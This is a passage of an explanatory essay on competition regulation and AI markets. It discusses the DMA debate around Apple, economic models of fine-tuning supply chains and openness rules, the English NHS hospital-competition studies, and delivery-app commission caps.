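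ICLE is mainly concerned about applying the DMA to these newer companies. It thinks designation could restrict their freedom to experiment with features, design and platform structure while the technology is still unsettled. Officials would also have to predict which companies will hold lasting power, and ICLE expects them to designate some that won't and miss some that will. However, it accepts that the current rules can deal with AI built into gatekeepers' own services, and it warns that new gatekeepers could become entrenched if regulators wait too long. ICLE's argument is about when to extend the law, so it gives little support to Apple's call for repeal.

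Rivals cannot replace every kind of investment. Another company can build a better assistant for the iPhone, but only Apple can improve iOS itself. If Apple spent less on iOS, every app on the phone could suffer, including those of the rivals that the DMA is meant to help. Apple also points out that some of the companies asking for access are gatekeepers themselves, and it wants the law to bar them from making such requests. Those companies could afford to build good products on Apple's technology, but their success might strengthen other large platforms more than it helped newcomers.

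### The cost of complying

A gatekeeper also has to spend time and money on compliance. Apple's submission mentions more than 200 meetings with the Commission. The blog post *Apple's Thoughts on the DMA* quotes a company statement that Apple's teams spend "thousands of hours" bringing new features to the EU within the rules. Even 10,000 hours is only about a year's work for six people, but the hours may matter more if they come from the few engineers who know a particular part of iOS. Apple argues that complying diverts resources from work that would benefit more users.

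Many compliance costs do not affect the decision to improve a product. Apple has to pay for lawyers, reports and consent screens whether or not it adds a new feature. Interoperability is different, because Apple says it must open a new feature to other companies as soon as it launches the feature in the EU. If that work adds 300 euros to the 800-euro cost of the third improvement in the table, the total is 1,100 euros, more than the improvement earns even at a margin of 10. Apple could also leave a feature out of its European products. *The EU's DMA fines, delayed features and unclear benefits* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that more companies are delaying or withholding features there.

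Uncertainty about the law has a similar effect. Apple complains that the Commission keeps changing its interpretation and has fined it for conduct that took place while the Commission was still working out its own view. If a company thinks there is a one-in-four chance that it will earn nothing from the third improvement, its expected earnings fall from 1,000 to 750 euros, and the improvement is no longer profitable. A risk confined to the EU would matter much less for a product sold worldwide. Specification decisions should reduce the uncertainty, but Apple says they create other problems. One such decision covered about 15 iOS functions, and the Commission published its preliminary findings after only two months.

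Apple further claims that some duties directly make its products worse, regardless of their effect on its investment. It says the Commission's decision on connected devices, such as smartwatches, means it can no longer guarantee that notifications stay encrypted all the way to the device. It also cites a survey of 5,000 Europeans by the trade research firm Nextrade, in which respondents reported a worse online experience since the DMA took effect. The encryption complaint concerns a specific loss of privacy, which users would have to weigh against a wider choice of watches. The survey is weaker evidence, since respondents cannot separate the DMA's effects from other online changes in the same period.

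In its review, the European Commission replied that the DMA imposes compliance costs only on gatekeepers, not on small businesses or start-ups. It expects these costs to shrink as gatekeepers learn to plan for the rules early in a product's development, and it reports first signs of this. It also suggests that some of the inconvenience for users comes from how gatekeepers have chosen to comply.

Confining the DMA's costs to gatekeepers answers the fear that it burdens small companies well, but it answers critics' worry about quality less well, because most Europeans use gatekeepers' products every day. The prediction that costs will fall is plausible for consent screens and reporting systems, which a company can build once and reuse. The cost of interoperability will probably fall more slowly, because each new feature requires more work, although planning for it from the start should make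 it cheaper.

*The EU's Marking of Its Own Digital Markets Act Homework Found Wanting*, published by AEI, a free-market think tank in Washington, endorses the criticism that the EU's review counted the benefits of the Digital Markets Act (DMA) and ignored its costs. That is slightly overstated, because the review has a passage on costs but does not quantify them. Apple's submission also gives no figure for the investment it has cancelled because of the DMA.

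## The view that it depends on the kind of competition: a model of the AI supply chain

A third view separates price competition (how strongly customers move between rivals when prices differ) from quality competition (how strongly they move when quality differs). A rule can strengthen one without the other, whereas supporters and critics of the DMA both tend to treat competition as a single force that a rule strengthens or weakens.

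*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models this idea mathematically for AI. In the model, consumers always gain from stronger quality competition. Stronger price competition lowers prices, but it also leads companies to spend less on improving their products. Consumers lose overall from price competition if improvements are cheap to make, because companies then have a lot of quality to cut.

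### One provider and two rival companies

The model has one AI provider and two downstream firms that build products on the provider's AI model and compete for the same consumers. Qian and colleagues give the example of legal software, where Harvey and Thomson Reuters both adapted OpenAI's models with their own legal data and sold the resulting assistants to lawyers.

The firms improve their products through fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on specialised data. The provider keeps its model on its own computers, so a firm has to upload its data and pay a fee, pF, for each unit. It then pays a second fee, pI, for inference, which means running the trained model to answer a request. OpenAI, for example, charged $6 per million tokens (fragments of words) to fine-tune its Davinci model and $12 per million to use the result.

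The quality of a firm's product is

q = α + V

where α is the quality of the provider's model before fine-tuning and V is the amount of data the firm uses. Fine-tuning has two costs besides the fees. The provider spends cF × V² on computing, and the firm spends cV × V² on preparing its data. Both costs rise with the square of V, so twice as much data costs four times as much. One reason is that training on more data takes more chips, which lose time communicating with each other. Another is that a firm looking for duplicates has to compare each item with all the others. Thomson Reuters reportedly spent 4,000 hours preparing 30,000 legal questions.

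The number of customers who buy from firm 1 is

d1 = 1 − p1 − θp(p1 − p2) + q1 + θq(q1 − q2)

where p1 and p2 are the two firms' prices and q1 and q2 their qualities. The number θp measures price competition. If it is high, a firm that charges slightly more than its rival loses many customers to it. The number θq does the same for quality. When the two firms offer the same quality at the same price, both terms disappear and each firm sells 1 + q − p. Competition in this model therefore moves customers between the firms without directly enlarging the market.

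Each firm earns

(p − pI) × d − pF × V − cV × V²

which is its margin on each sale times the number of sales, minus the fine-tuning fee and the cost of preparing data. The provider earns the following amount from each of the two firms:

pI × d + pF × V − cF × V²

The provider first announces its two fees, and the firms then choose how much data to use. After seeing each other's quality, the firms set their prices, and consumers buy. Firms choose quality before price because a company can change a price much faster than a product. Qian and colleagues solve the model backwards, from the firms' prices to the provider's fees, so that each company anticipates how the others will react.

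They judge a policy by consumer surplus, the most buyers would pay minus what they do pay. In the solution both firms behave alike, and consumer surplus is d², where d = 1 + q − p. Consumers therefore gain from a change only if the price falls by more than the quality does, or the quality rises by more than the price.

### Why price competition reduces quality

Suppose for now that the provider's fees stay the same. When θp rises, each firm cuts its price to avoid losing customers to the other, and its margin shrinks. An improvement then earns less because, as Weisman explains, each customer it attracts brings in less money. Both firms therefore use less data for fine-tuning. Qian and colleagues prove that, at fixed fees, more price competition always lowers both the price and the quality of the products, and more quality competition always raises both.

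The table shows the effect of raising θp from 0.5 to 2, with α = 0, θq = 0.5, an inference fee of 0.2 and a fine-tuning fee of 0.1. All units are arbitrary. Because α is zero, V equals the quality of the product.

| Cost of preparing data (cV) | Price competition (θp) | Quality (V) | Price | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
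| 0.5 | 2 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.71 |

When data is expensive to prepare, the firms do little fine-tuning even under weak price competition. Quality can fall by only about 0.14, while the price falls by 0.19, so consumers gain. When data is cheap to prepare, the firms start with much better products. The price falls by 0.39, but quality falls by 0.56, and consumers lose almost a third of their surplus.

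### How the provider responds

When firms cut back on fine-tuning, their provider loses fine-tuning fees, and also inference fees because worse products attract fewer users. Qian and colleagues show that the provider therefore lowers the fine-tuning fee when price competition between the firms increases, which encourages them to use more data again. When quality competition increases, the firms want more fine-tuning anyway, and the provider raises the fee.

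The provider raises the inference fee if fine-tuning is expensive and lowers it if fine-tuning is cheap. Cheaper products bring in more users and more requests, which gives the provider a reason to charge more for each request. But a lower fee would widen the firms' margins and so make fine-tuning more worthwhile. When fine-tuning is expensive, a lower fee produces little extra data, so the provider has less reason to lower it.

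In the next table, the provider chooses both fees. Price competition rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and α and θq are unchanged. In the low-cost case, cF is 0.3 and cV is 0.42. In the high-cost case, both are 0.5.

| | Low costs, θp = 0.5 | Low costs, θp = 0.8 | High costs, θp = 0.5 | High costs, θp = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning fee | 0.151 | 0.086 | 0.154 | 0.103 |
| Inference fee | 0.508 | 0.545 | 0.505 | 0.528 |
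| Quality (V) | 0.531 | 0.475 | 0.322 | 0.299 |
| Price | 0.917 | 0.877 | 0.832 | 0.804 |
| Consumer surplus | 0.377 | 0.358 | 0.241 | 0.246 |
| Provider's profit | 0.614 | 0.598 | 0.491 | 0.496 |
| Each firm's profit | 0.053 | 0.063 | 0.059 | 0.061 |

If the provider had kept its original fees in the low-cost case, quality would have fallen from 0.53 to 0.33. Because it makes fine-tuning cheaper, quality falls only to 0.48. Consumers still lose, because quality falls by 0.056 and the price by only 0.040. In the high-cost case, quality falls by 0.023 and the price by 0.028, so consumers gain slightly.

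Qian and colleagues prove that more price competition reduces consumer surplus when cF + 2cV is below a threshold and increases it otherwise. For the change in the table, the threshold is about 1.36. The sum is 1.14 in the low-cost case, so consumer surplus falls, and 1.5 in the high-cost case, so it rises.

The provider pays cF × V² for computing. The cost of preparing data counts twice because the provider has to lower its fine-tuning fee to get firms to use more data. A firm that already uses V units of data would pay another 2cV × V to prepare one more, so it will do this only if the fee is low enough to make up for it. The provider has to charge the lower fee on all V units, which reduces its revenue by 2cV × V².

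One passage of the paper's policy discussion reverses this result. The paper's practical advice follows the reversed version, in which price competition may hurt consumers in healthcare and finance, where data is expensive to prepare, and help them in e-commerce, where it is cheap. The proofs and the figures above imply that price competition is instead more likely to help consumers of medical or financial AI products and more likely to hurt consumers of e-commerce tools.

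### Who profits from more price competition

The downstream firms' profits rise in both cases, although economists usually expect price competition to reduce profits. In the low-cost case, each firm earns about 0.053 less from sales after paying for inference but saves about 0.062 on data preparation and fine-tuning fees. The firms had been spending a lot to keep up with each other, and price competition gives both a reason to spend less. Qian and colleagues point out that a policy can benefit the provider, the firms and the consumers at once, as it does in the high-cost case.

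The provider's profit falls in the low-cost case and rises in the high-cost one, as consumer surplus does. The equations imply that the provider's profit is always (1 + α) × d and consumer surplus is d², so the two rise and fall together as competition changes. A provider in this model would oppose price competition among its customers only where that competition would also hurt consumers. The downstream firms' interests are a worse guide to what benefits consumers, since these firms can gain from a change that makes everybody else worse off.

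### Stronger quality competition

When θq rises, a firm wins more customers by offering a better product than its rival, so both firms use more data. Qian and colleagues prove that consumers always gain. In the high-cost case with θp at 0.5, raising θq from 0.5 to 0.6 increases quality from 0.322 to 0.345 and consumer surplus from 0.241 to 0.260, while the price rises only from 0.832 to 0.835. Under some conditions the price falls, because the provider lowers its inference fee and the firms pass on part of the saving.

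The downstream firms' profits always fall, in the example from 0.059 to 0.052 each. Both firms pay for extra data and improve their products by the same amount, so neither takes customers from the other. The provider also raises its fine-tuning fee, from 0.154 to 0.180, and its profit always increases. Downstream firms would therefore probably resist a policy that strengthens quality competition, while a provider would have reason to support it.

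The "always" result is proved only for cases where fine-tuning costs are high enough for the two firms to settle on a stable level of investment. In the low-cost case, that condition fails if θq rises from 0.5 to 0.6, so the model makes no prediction even for a change that small. The model also has only two firms, and neither can leave the market. If lower profits drove one out, consumers would face a single seller, and the gain from quality competition could disappear. This risk seems greatest in specialised markets with few customers.

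### Compute subsidies and cheaper computing

Qian and colleagues compare these policies with compute subsidies, in which a government pays part of the cost of computing. Beijing sets aside 100 million yuan a year for companies that provide large AI models and covers up to 30% of their computing costs. Shenzhen offers 500 million yuan and covers up to 50%.

In the model, the government pays a share of the provider's fine-tuning cost. The provider then lowers its fine-tuning fee, the firms use more data, and consumers always gain. The gain can be worth the public money only if cF + 2cV is below a threshold, which differs from the one for price competition. When costs are high, the firms add little data even at the lower fee, so consumers gain little for the money spent.

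The size of the subsidy matters too. In the low-cost case with θp at 0.5, a 30% subsidy raises consumer surplus by 0.078 and costs the government 0.072. A 50% subsidy raises consumer surplus by 0.155 but costs 0.158, because the government pays a larger share of a larger cost. In the high-cost case, even a 10% subsidy costs slightly more than consumers gain. These figures illustrate the mechanism but do not evaluate the programmes in Beijing or Shenzhen, whose costs and benefits nobody has measured in the model's terms. Comparing the whole public cost with consumers' gain is also a strict test, because it ignores higher profits.

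A subsidy always increases the provider's profit, but it reduces the downstream firms' profits if computing is expensive enough. When computing is expensive, the fine-tuning fee is high, so the firms use little data and save little when the fee falls. They still have to prepare more data to keep up with each other, and they may pay a higher inference fee because better products bring in more requests.

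When computing becomes cheaper on its own, for example through better chips, the effects are the same: consumers and the provider gain, while the firms may lose. Cheaper computing also changes which policies work. Suppose cF in the high-cost case falls from 0.5 to 0.3 while cV stays at 0.5. The total falls to 1.3, just below the break-even point of 1.36, and raising θp from 0.5 to 0.8 now reduces consumer surplus from 0.296 to 0.293. Qian and colleagues conclude that as computing becomes cheaper, governments should be more careful with price competition and look more favourably on subsidies.

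That conclusion depends on the cost of data preparation, which better chips do not necessarily reduce. If cV were 0.7, the total would stay above 1.36 even with free computing, and the same increase in price competition would still help consumers.

### What the model leaves out

The quality of the provider's own model, α, is fixed, so the provider never decides whether to spend money on training a better one, which is the investment critics of the DMA worry about most. The provider's profit grows with the square of 1 + α, which suggests that a policy that makes its business more profitable also increases what it would gain from a better model, and that quality competition between downstream firms would therefore encourage the provider to invest as well. But this reasoning applies to a provider without rivals, and a rule like the DMA is meant to create rivals.

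In the model, the provider also pays nothing to answer requests, which is unrealistic since inference uses a lot of computing power. This matters less, because a constant cost per request would lower sales, profits and consumer surplus in the examples but would not change the point at which price competition starts to hurt consumers.

Having only one provider is a more serious simplification. Downstream firms in the model have to accept the provider's fees, whereas real firms can often choose between several providers. The provider in the model lowers its fees to keep its customers investing, and competition between providers would also push those fees down. But even if the provider could charge only what an extra unit of each service costs it, price competition between the downstream firms would still reduce fine-tuning, and consumers would still lose where costs were low enough.

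The policies Qian and colleagues have in mind are mostly transparency rules. For price competition, they cite the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requiring the ticket seller Ticketmaster to show full prices upfront, and the labels on which American internet providers must display their monthly prices. For quality competition, they cite the FTC's cases against Fashion Nova, a clothing retailer it accused of hiding reviews below four stars, and DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer".

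DMA duties would apply to the provider, whereas the competition in the model is between the firms that buy from it. A single duty may also strengthen both price and quality competition. If customers can take their data with them, they can leave for a cheaper product as easily as for a better one. Nobody has measured θp or θq for an AI market, so the model can't show which effect would be larger. Regulators can still usefully ask, for each duty, whether customers who can leave more easily would mainly be looking for a lower price or a better product.

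### Whether firms still fine-tune this way

The economic model depends on firms paying an AI provider to fine-tune its model on the provider's computers. This was a reasonable description of the market when OpenAI offered the service widely, but it fits late 2026 less well. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform to new customers on 7 May 2026, and in July also shut out customers who had not recently used a fine-tuned model. The remaining customers cannot start new training after 6 January 2027. Their existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models, which it will do for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January.

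Thomson Reuters, one of the two companies in the paper's main example, has also changed its approach. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it began with commercial models and light fine-tuning, which made the models better at the tasks it trained them for and worse at others. It then took an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, and trained it further on 200 billion tokens, including legal, regulatory and news material. Thomson Reuters' *Thomson technical report* names models from Alibaba's Qwen family as the starting point and contrasts the work with "the superficiality of narrow fine-tuning".

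The company that made the original model does not host this kind of training, so the provider in the economic model loses its fine-tuning fee and some of its inference fees. The new model handles about 5% to 10% of the inference in CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' legal assistant, which still uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. SiliconANGLE reports that customers' administrators can choose other models even for the document-review tool where Thomson Reuters' own model is the default.

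Other companies have made similar choices. Lorica describes how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built its own model on Kimi K2.5, an open model, and how C3 AI, a business software company, has done the same through five generations of models. C3 AI first gave standard models access to its documentation, but they passed only 11% of its coding tests. Agents and other tools raised the best models' score to about 60%, but answers then took roughly two minutes.

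Some companies still fine-tune models on other companies' computers. Reddit uses Amazon's Nova Forge, which supplies partly trained models and manages the training, an arrangement close to the one in the economic model. Together AI advertises hosted training for open models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi through *Together Post-Training*. It did not develop those models, and a customer can take the same open model to another host if Together AI's fees are too high.

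A smaller margin still gives firms that train their own models a reason to spend less on quality. The provider's response is less certain, because a firm that trains an open model on rented computers has no single provider that would lower its fees to keep it investing. For these firms, the first table, which holds fees fixed, is a better guide than the second, and it shows larger losses of quality.

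Thomson Reuters spent about $40 million over two years on people and infrastructure, while the final training run cost less than $450,000. It could also draw on more than 3,000 legal and tax experts and decades of organised content. If other firms' costs look similar, cheaper computing will only modestly reduce the total cost of improving a product, and price competition will become harmful more slowly than Qian and colleagues suggest.

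### A rule for the provider that can backfire

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, study what happens if the law requires the provider itself to be fully open, meaning that it has to publish the information and tools that make its model easier to adapt. They count writing prompts and connecting a model to other software as "fine-tuning", so OpenAI's withdrawal from hosted fine-tuning affects their argument less.

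The model has two periods. In the first, the only provider is the incumbent, which chooses a high or a low fee and decides how open to make its AI model. A downstream firm then adapts the AI model into a product, which costs less the more open the AI model is. In the second period, a rival provider enters with a low fee, and the firm can switch to it.

The incumbent's openness has made the rival's model easier to adapt too, for instance because the firm can reuse published tools. On the other side, the firm has learned how the incumbent's model behaves, and the more people have used its product, the more it has learned. It stays with the incumbent if

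k × Q ≥ η

where Q is the quality of its product in the first period, which also determines how much people use it. The number k measures how much the experience helps, and η is how open the incumbent has been.

The incumbent's best choice depends on k. When k is small, experience helps little and keeping the firm would cost too much, so the incumbent is fully open, charges the high fee while it can, and lets the firm leave. When k is larger, the incumbent still charges the high fee but limits its openness so that the firm stays. When k is larger still, it switches to the low fee, which encourages the firm to build a better product and gain more experience. That experience keeps the firm from leaving even though the incumbent is fairly open.

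Requiring full openness changes nothing when k is small, because the incumbent is already fully open. When k is medium, the rule makes the model easier to adapt while the fee stays high, so total welfare (consumer surplus plus the profits of both providers and the downstream firm) rises. When k is large, the rule can backfire, because full openness makes the rival's model so easy to adapt that the incumbent can no longer keep the downstream firm. The incumbent then has no reason to charge a low fee, so it raises the fee and earns what it can in the first period.

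The next table shows this calculation for k = 0.26. The other values, fees of 0.5 or 2.5 and revenue of 5 per unit of use, come from the illustrations by Xu and colleagues.

| | No rule | Full openness required |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent's fee in period 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Quality of the product in period 1 | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| Provider in period 2 | Incumbent | Rival |
| Quality of the product in period 2 | 13.6 | 14.1 |
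| Total welfare | 158.7 | 154.2 |

The rule improves the product later, because the firm moves to a model that has become easier to adapt. But the higher fee makes the product much worse at first, and this early loss in quality is larger than the later gain. Xu and colleagues call this the openness trap.

In this example, the trap occurs only in a narrow range of k. The analysis covers k from 0 to about 0.267, and the rule reduces welfare only when k is above about 0.257. At k = 0.25, the incumbent also raises its fee from 0.5 to 2.5, but welfare still increases from 145.4 to 154.2. The trap can disappear if the downstream firm can apply part of its experience to another provider's model. A firm that already works with several providers, as Thomson Reuters does, probably carries over much of what it learns.

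Xu and colleagues also find that a subsidy covering part of the downstream firm's fee can fail in a way that is impossible in the model of Qian and colleagues. In the example Xu and colleagues give, the low fee is 0.8, the high fee is 2.5 and the subsidy is 0.5. For some values of k, the subsidy makes the high fee more profitable for the incumbent than the low one, so the amount the downstream firm pays after the subsidy rises from 0.8 to 2.0. The product gets worse and consumers are worse off. This happens only for k between about 0.180 and 0.187, so it is also an unusual case.

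The two papers differ because the incumbent in the second one has a future customer to keep. It charges a low fee now to earn more later, and a policy that makes later business less valuable, or current business more valuable, can end the low fee. The provider in Qian and colleagues' model sells only once and has no rival, so it passes on part of any saving. AI providers that charge little now to win customers for later resemble the incumbent more closely, so a regulator would have to consider how a new duty might change their fees. Both papers hold the quality of the underlying model fixed, and Xu and colleagues leave investment in better models, among other questions, for later research.

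## Whether lower prices bring lower quality: hospitals, app commissions and AI providers

The supply-chain models predict that price competition can make products worse, but evidence from real markets is scarce. English hospitals provide the closest natural experiment. In the 1990s they competed for contracts at negotiated prices, and from 2006 they competed for patients at prices the government set. Patients paid nothing in either period.

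Robert Dorfman and Peter Steiner derived a formula in 1954 that shows why the difference might matter. It describes a seller that chooses both its price and its quality:

share of the price spent on quality = quality elasticity ÷ price elasticity

The quality elasticity is the percentage by which sales grow when quality improves by 1%, and the price elasticity is the percentage by which they grow when the price falls by 1%. Suppose a product costs €5 to supply before any spending on quality, and the quality elasticity is 0.5. With a price elasticity of 2, the seller charges €20 and spends a quarter of that, €5, on quality. If the price elasticity rises to 4, the seller charges €8 and spends an eighth of that, €1, on quality.

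When a regulator fixes the price, sellers can attract customers only through quality. More competition should then improve quality, as long as the price exceeds the cost of serving one more customer.

### When hospitals negotiated prices

The National Health Service (NHS), which runs most British hospitals, operated an "internal market" from 1991 to 1997. Local health authorities stopped managing hospitals and started buying care from them. *Does competition between hospitals improve clinical quality?* (Bevan and Skellern, 2011) compares this market with the one a later government built in England.

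| | 1991–97 | From 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a treatment | Hospital and buyer negotiated it | Department of Health set it |
| Who chose the hospital | Mostly the health authority | The patient, advised by a family doctor |
| Public information on quality | Very little | Death rates, infection rates and waiting times on a website (from 2007) |
| Financial surpluses | Hospitals could not keep them | The best-performing hospitals could keep them |

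Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and quality*, measured hospital quality by the share of heart attack patients who died, and competition by how many other hospitals were nearby. The government introduced competition in 1991, promoted it until 1995, played it down for two years and then discouraged it. The researchers could therefore check whether hospitals with many neighbours did worse than isolated ones when competition was strongest.

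Hospitals in competitive areas had higher death rates, and according to Bristol's summary of the 2003 working paper by Propper and colleagues, the gap was widest around 1995. Over the whole period, the extra deaths outnumbered the lives saved by better technology, a gain that Hospital Healthcare Europe (2008) put at 7%. But waiting times fell in the same areas.

Health authorities could see waiting times and prices, but not death rates, because the NHS did not publish the figures for heart attacks until 1999. According to a University of Bristol article on this research, buyers who cannot observe quality respond mostly to price, so hospitals compete on price and cut costs. In the formula's terms, competition raised the price elasticity and left the quality elasticity low.

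It is uncertain whether competition lowered prices. Prices fell during the internal market, but Söderlund and colleagues found no sign that they were lower where competition was stronger. Hospitals may instead have moved staff and money from care that buyers couldn't see to shortening waiting lists, which were visible to buyers. That would have raised death rates even if prices had stayed the same. The working paper also allows that hospitals may have neglected emergency care while improving treatments for which patients or doctors could choose another hospital, since ambulances take heart attack patients to a nearby hospital whatever its reputation.

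New Jersey stopped regulating hospital prices in 1992, while neighbouring New York kept its rules unchanged. Kevin Volpp and colleagues compared heart attack deaths in the two states from 1990 to 1996 and found that New Jersey's death rate rose relative to New York's after the change. They had no data on whether prices in New Jersey fell.

### When the government set the price

Hospitals in the second English market did not compete on price. In 2004 and 2005 the government began paying hospitals a fixed national price for each procedure, so a hospital's income depended on how many patients it treated. From January 2006 family doctors had to offer patients who needed planned treatment a choice of at least four hospitals.

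The reform applied everywhere in England, so researchers had no unaffected region for comparison. Instead, they compared hospitals that had several rivals nearby with hospitals that had few or none. The reform should have affected the first group more, because a right to choose means little to a patient with only one hospital within reach.

Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues (2011), in *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?*, followed heart attack patients from 2002 to 2008 and counted deaths within 30 days. Death rates followed the same trend in more and less competitive areas until mid-2006, then fell faster where patients had more choice. Where the competition index was one standard deviation higher, the death rate fell by an extra 0.31 percentage points a year, against an average death rate of 13.82%. That is roughly one additional life saved each year for every 320 heart attack patients.

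In *Death by Market Power*, Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013) compared whole hospitals before and after the reform. They measured competition with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of hospitals' market shares, which is lower when patients are spread among more hospitals. A good hospital attracts patients from far away and so may appear to face many rivals, which would make competition look more beneficial than it is. To avoid this, they calculated the index from the hospital choices that patients' locations would predict. A hospital with a 10% lower index in 2003 had a 2.9% larger fall in heart attack deaths among patients aged 35 to 74. According to Bevan and Skellern, Gaynor and his co-authors estimated that the reform saved about 4,800 years of life annually.

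Hospitals were competing for hip patients, not heart attack patients, so the effect on heart attack deaths needs explaining. Both teams suppose that a hospital under pressure improves its management, which benefits every ward. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found some support for this in data from 2005 and 2006, where one additional nearby rival was associated with better management scores and 9.5% fewer heart attack deaths. They needed variation in the number of hospitals that was unrelated to quality, so they used politics, since governments avoid closing hospitals in constituencies they might lose. But Bevan and Skellern point out that a hospital safe from closure may also be more stable, and better for that reason.

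### Whether the reform caused the improvement

These results appeared while the government was trying to pass a law extending competition in the NHS, and provoked a bitter dispute. In *Bad science concerning NHS competition*, Pollock, Macfarlane and Greener (2012) accused Cooper and his co-authors of data dredging (searching data until a pattern turns up) and of claiming a causal link where there was none. In a reply on the LSE politics blog, the economists objected that their critics had offered no theory of how competition at fixed prices could harm patients, and no evidence that it had.

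Bevan and Skellern judged the two studies "serious and rigorous" but pointed out that the government's 2000 national plan for heart disease could explain the results if it had helped cities more than the countryside. Experts credit that plan with large reductions in heart attack deaths. Gaynor and his co-authors tested this explanation by adding data on ambulance times, clot-dissolving drugs and other parts of the plan, and the estimated benefit of competition grew. The use of those drugs had increased mostly in rural areas, where hospitals have few rivals.

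Timing is a bigger difficulty. Gravelle, Moscelli and colleagues (2014), in *Patient choice and the effects of hospital market structure on mortality*, estimated the effect of having more rivals separately for each year from 2002/3 to 2010/11. At the start, hospitals with more rivals had higher death rates for heart attacks and hip fractures. This gap began shrinking before 2006, when patients gained the right to choose their hospital, and the yearly estimates show no obvious break at that point. Comparing only the averages before and after 2006 would attribute all of this change to the reform.

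When Gravelle and colleagues included all heart attack patients over 35, the effect of rivals was no longer statistically significant. They found no effect on stroke deaths in any year. Hospitals that did well on heart attacks were also barely more likely to do well on strokes or hip fractures, so heart attack deaths are a poor guide to a hospital's general quality.

Gravelle and colleagues suspect that several policies together reduced the disadvantage, including the move from negotiated budgets to payment per patient. If they are right, fixed prices may have contributed more than patient choice. That would still support the view that the effect of competition depends on how prices are set, though the evidence is indirect.

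### When the fixed price is too low

Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani (2020), in *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS*, studied operations for which hospitals actually competed. They counted emergency readmissions within 28 days of a hip or knee replacement, and both readmissions and deaths after heart bypass surgery. They also corrected for the possibility that sicker patients had begun choosing different hospitals.

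After 2006, quality fell where hospitals had more rivals. The risk of an emergency return after a hip replacement rose by 0.57 percentage points at a hospital with an average number of rivals, compared with a hospital with none. That is about a tenth of the earlier risk of 5.72%. For knee replacements, the rise was 0.30 points on a base of 1.9%. Waiting times grew, and patients went home sooner. Competition made no difference to bypass surgery.

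Moscelli and colleagues think the fixed price explains the contrast. Their rough calculations suggest that hospitals lost more money on each hip or knee replacement than on each bypass. A hospital that loses money on each patient has no financial reason to attract more, and when competition is stronger, good quality attracts more patients and so adds to its losses. This is the theory that the LSE economists said their critics lacked. American evidence fits it too. Gowrisankaran and Town found that competition raised deaths among Californian heart attack patients on Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, and attributed this to payments that were too low.

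At the same time, Moscelli and colleagues found, the reform reduced deaths from heart attacks and emergency hip fractures at hospitals with more rivals, perhaps because surgeons moved effort from planned operations to emergencies. The studies of emergency and planned care therefore need not contradict each other, and a single measure of quality would have missed one of the two effects.

When platform rules make a gatekeeper open a phone function free of charge, each additional rival that uses it adds costs but no revenue, much as a hospital loses money on a hip operation that pays less than it costs. Unlike a hospital, the gatekeeper also competes with the companies it serves. On prices to the public, the DMA is closer to the 1990s hospital market, because it leaves companies free to compete on both price and quality. But AI customers can try several models on their own work before they buy,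 whereas health authorities could not try out a heart ward.

### Caps on delivery commissions

During the pandemic, many American cities capped the commission that food delivery apps could charge restaurants. San Francisco, Seattle and Washington, D.C. set the cap at 15% of the order, according to ITIF (2020), a think tank that opposed the caps and called the market "incredibly competitive". *Price Controls in a Multi-Sided Market* (Sullivan, 2023) reports that caps covered 22% of restaurants by April 2021, and notes that they gave economists a rare chance to compare similar platform markets under different rules.

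A delivery app charges both restaurants and diners, so it can make up for lower restaurant commissions by raising diners' fees. In the 2024 version of the paper, Sullivan describes two opposing effects. Higher fees for diners reduce orders, which makes the app less valuable to restaurants too. But lower commissions bring more restaurants onto the app and allow them to charge less for food, which benefits diners. Theory alone cannot determine which effect is larger.

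Cities had introduced the caps mainly to help independent restaurants. In *Regulating Powerful Platforms* (2024), Zhuoxin Li and Gang Wang found that independent restaurants in those cities lost orders and revenue, while chains gained. The apps had raised delivery fees and become less likely to recommend independent restaurants to diners. Recommendations are a large part of what a small restaurant's commission pays for, so the apps had in effect lowered the quality of their service to these restaurants.

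Lower commissions could still be an improvement. Sullivan (2025), in *Fee Optimality in a Two-Sided Market*, estimates that restaurant commissions are nearly twice as high as would be best for society, mainly because apps do not fully account for how much diners value a wide choice of restaurants. He finds that diners' fees are already close to the best level. A cap on commissions alone would therefore correct commissions but probably push diners' fees away from that level.

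Apps can easily adjust their recommendations without anyone noticing, much as hospitals in the 1990s could adjust unseen care. A rule on an AI platform's fees would carry the same risk if the platform also decides which products its users see. The DMA's ban on self-preferencing covers part of this problem, but it would not prevent an app from favouring one outside company over another for commercial reasons, which is closer to what happened to independent restaurants.

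### What app developers did with lower fees

Apple reduced its commissions in the EU when the DMA's duties took effect in March 2024. Developers who accepted the new terms paid 17% on App Store sales, down from 30%, and those who qualified for a lower rate paid 10%. Developers paid another 3% if they used Apple's payment system. They also owed €0.50 for each installation of an app beyond the first million in a year.

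A 2025 study by the consultancy Analysis Group, paid for by Apple, compared prices before and after developers switched to these terms. Commissions fell by about ten percentage points on average, but around nine in ten products cost the same or more. Developers saved about €20 million, and more than 86% of that went to companies outside the EU. Apple presented the study as proof that the DMA had failed to lower prices.

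The main finding is plausible, but it does not show that the rules have no benefits. Developers chose whether to switch, so those in the study may differ from the rest. The comparison covers only the first months, before new apps could enter and compete on price. Many developers use similar prices across countries and have little reason to revise them for a fee cut in one region.

Prices stayed the same for a simpler reason. If supplying an app to one more user costs almost nothing, the same price earns the developer the most whether it keeps 70% or 80% of the revenue. The lower fee makes each sale more profitable but gives the developer no reason to change the price, whether or not it has rivals.

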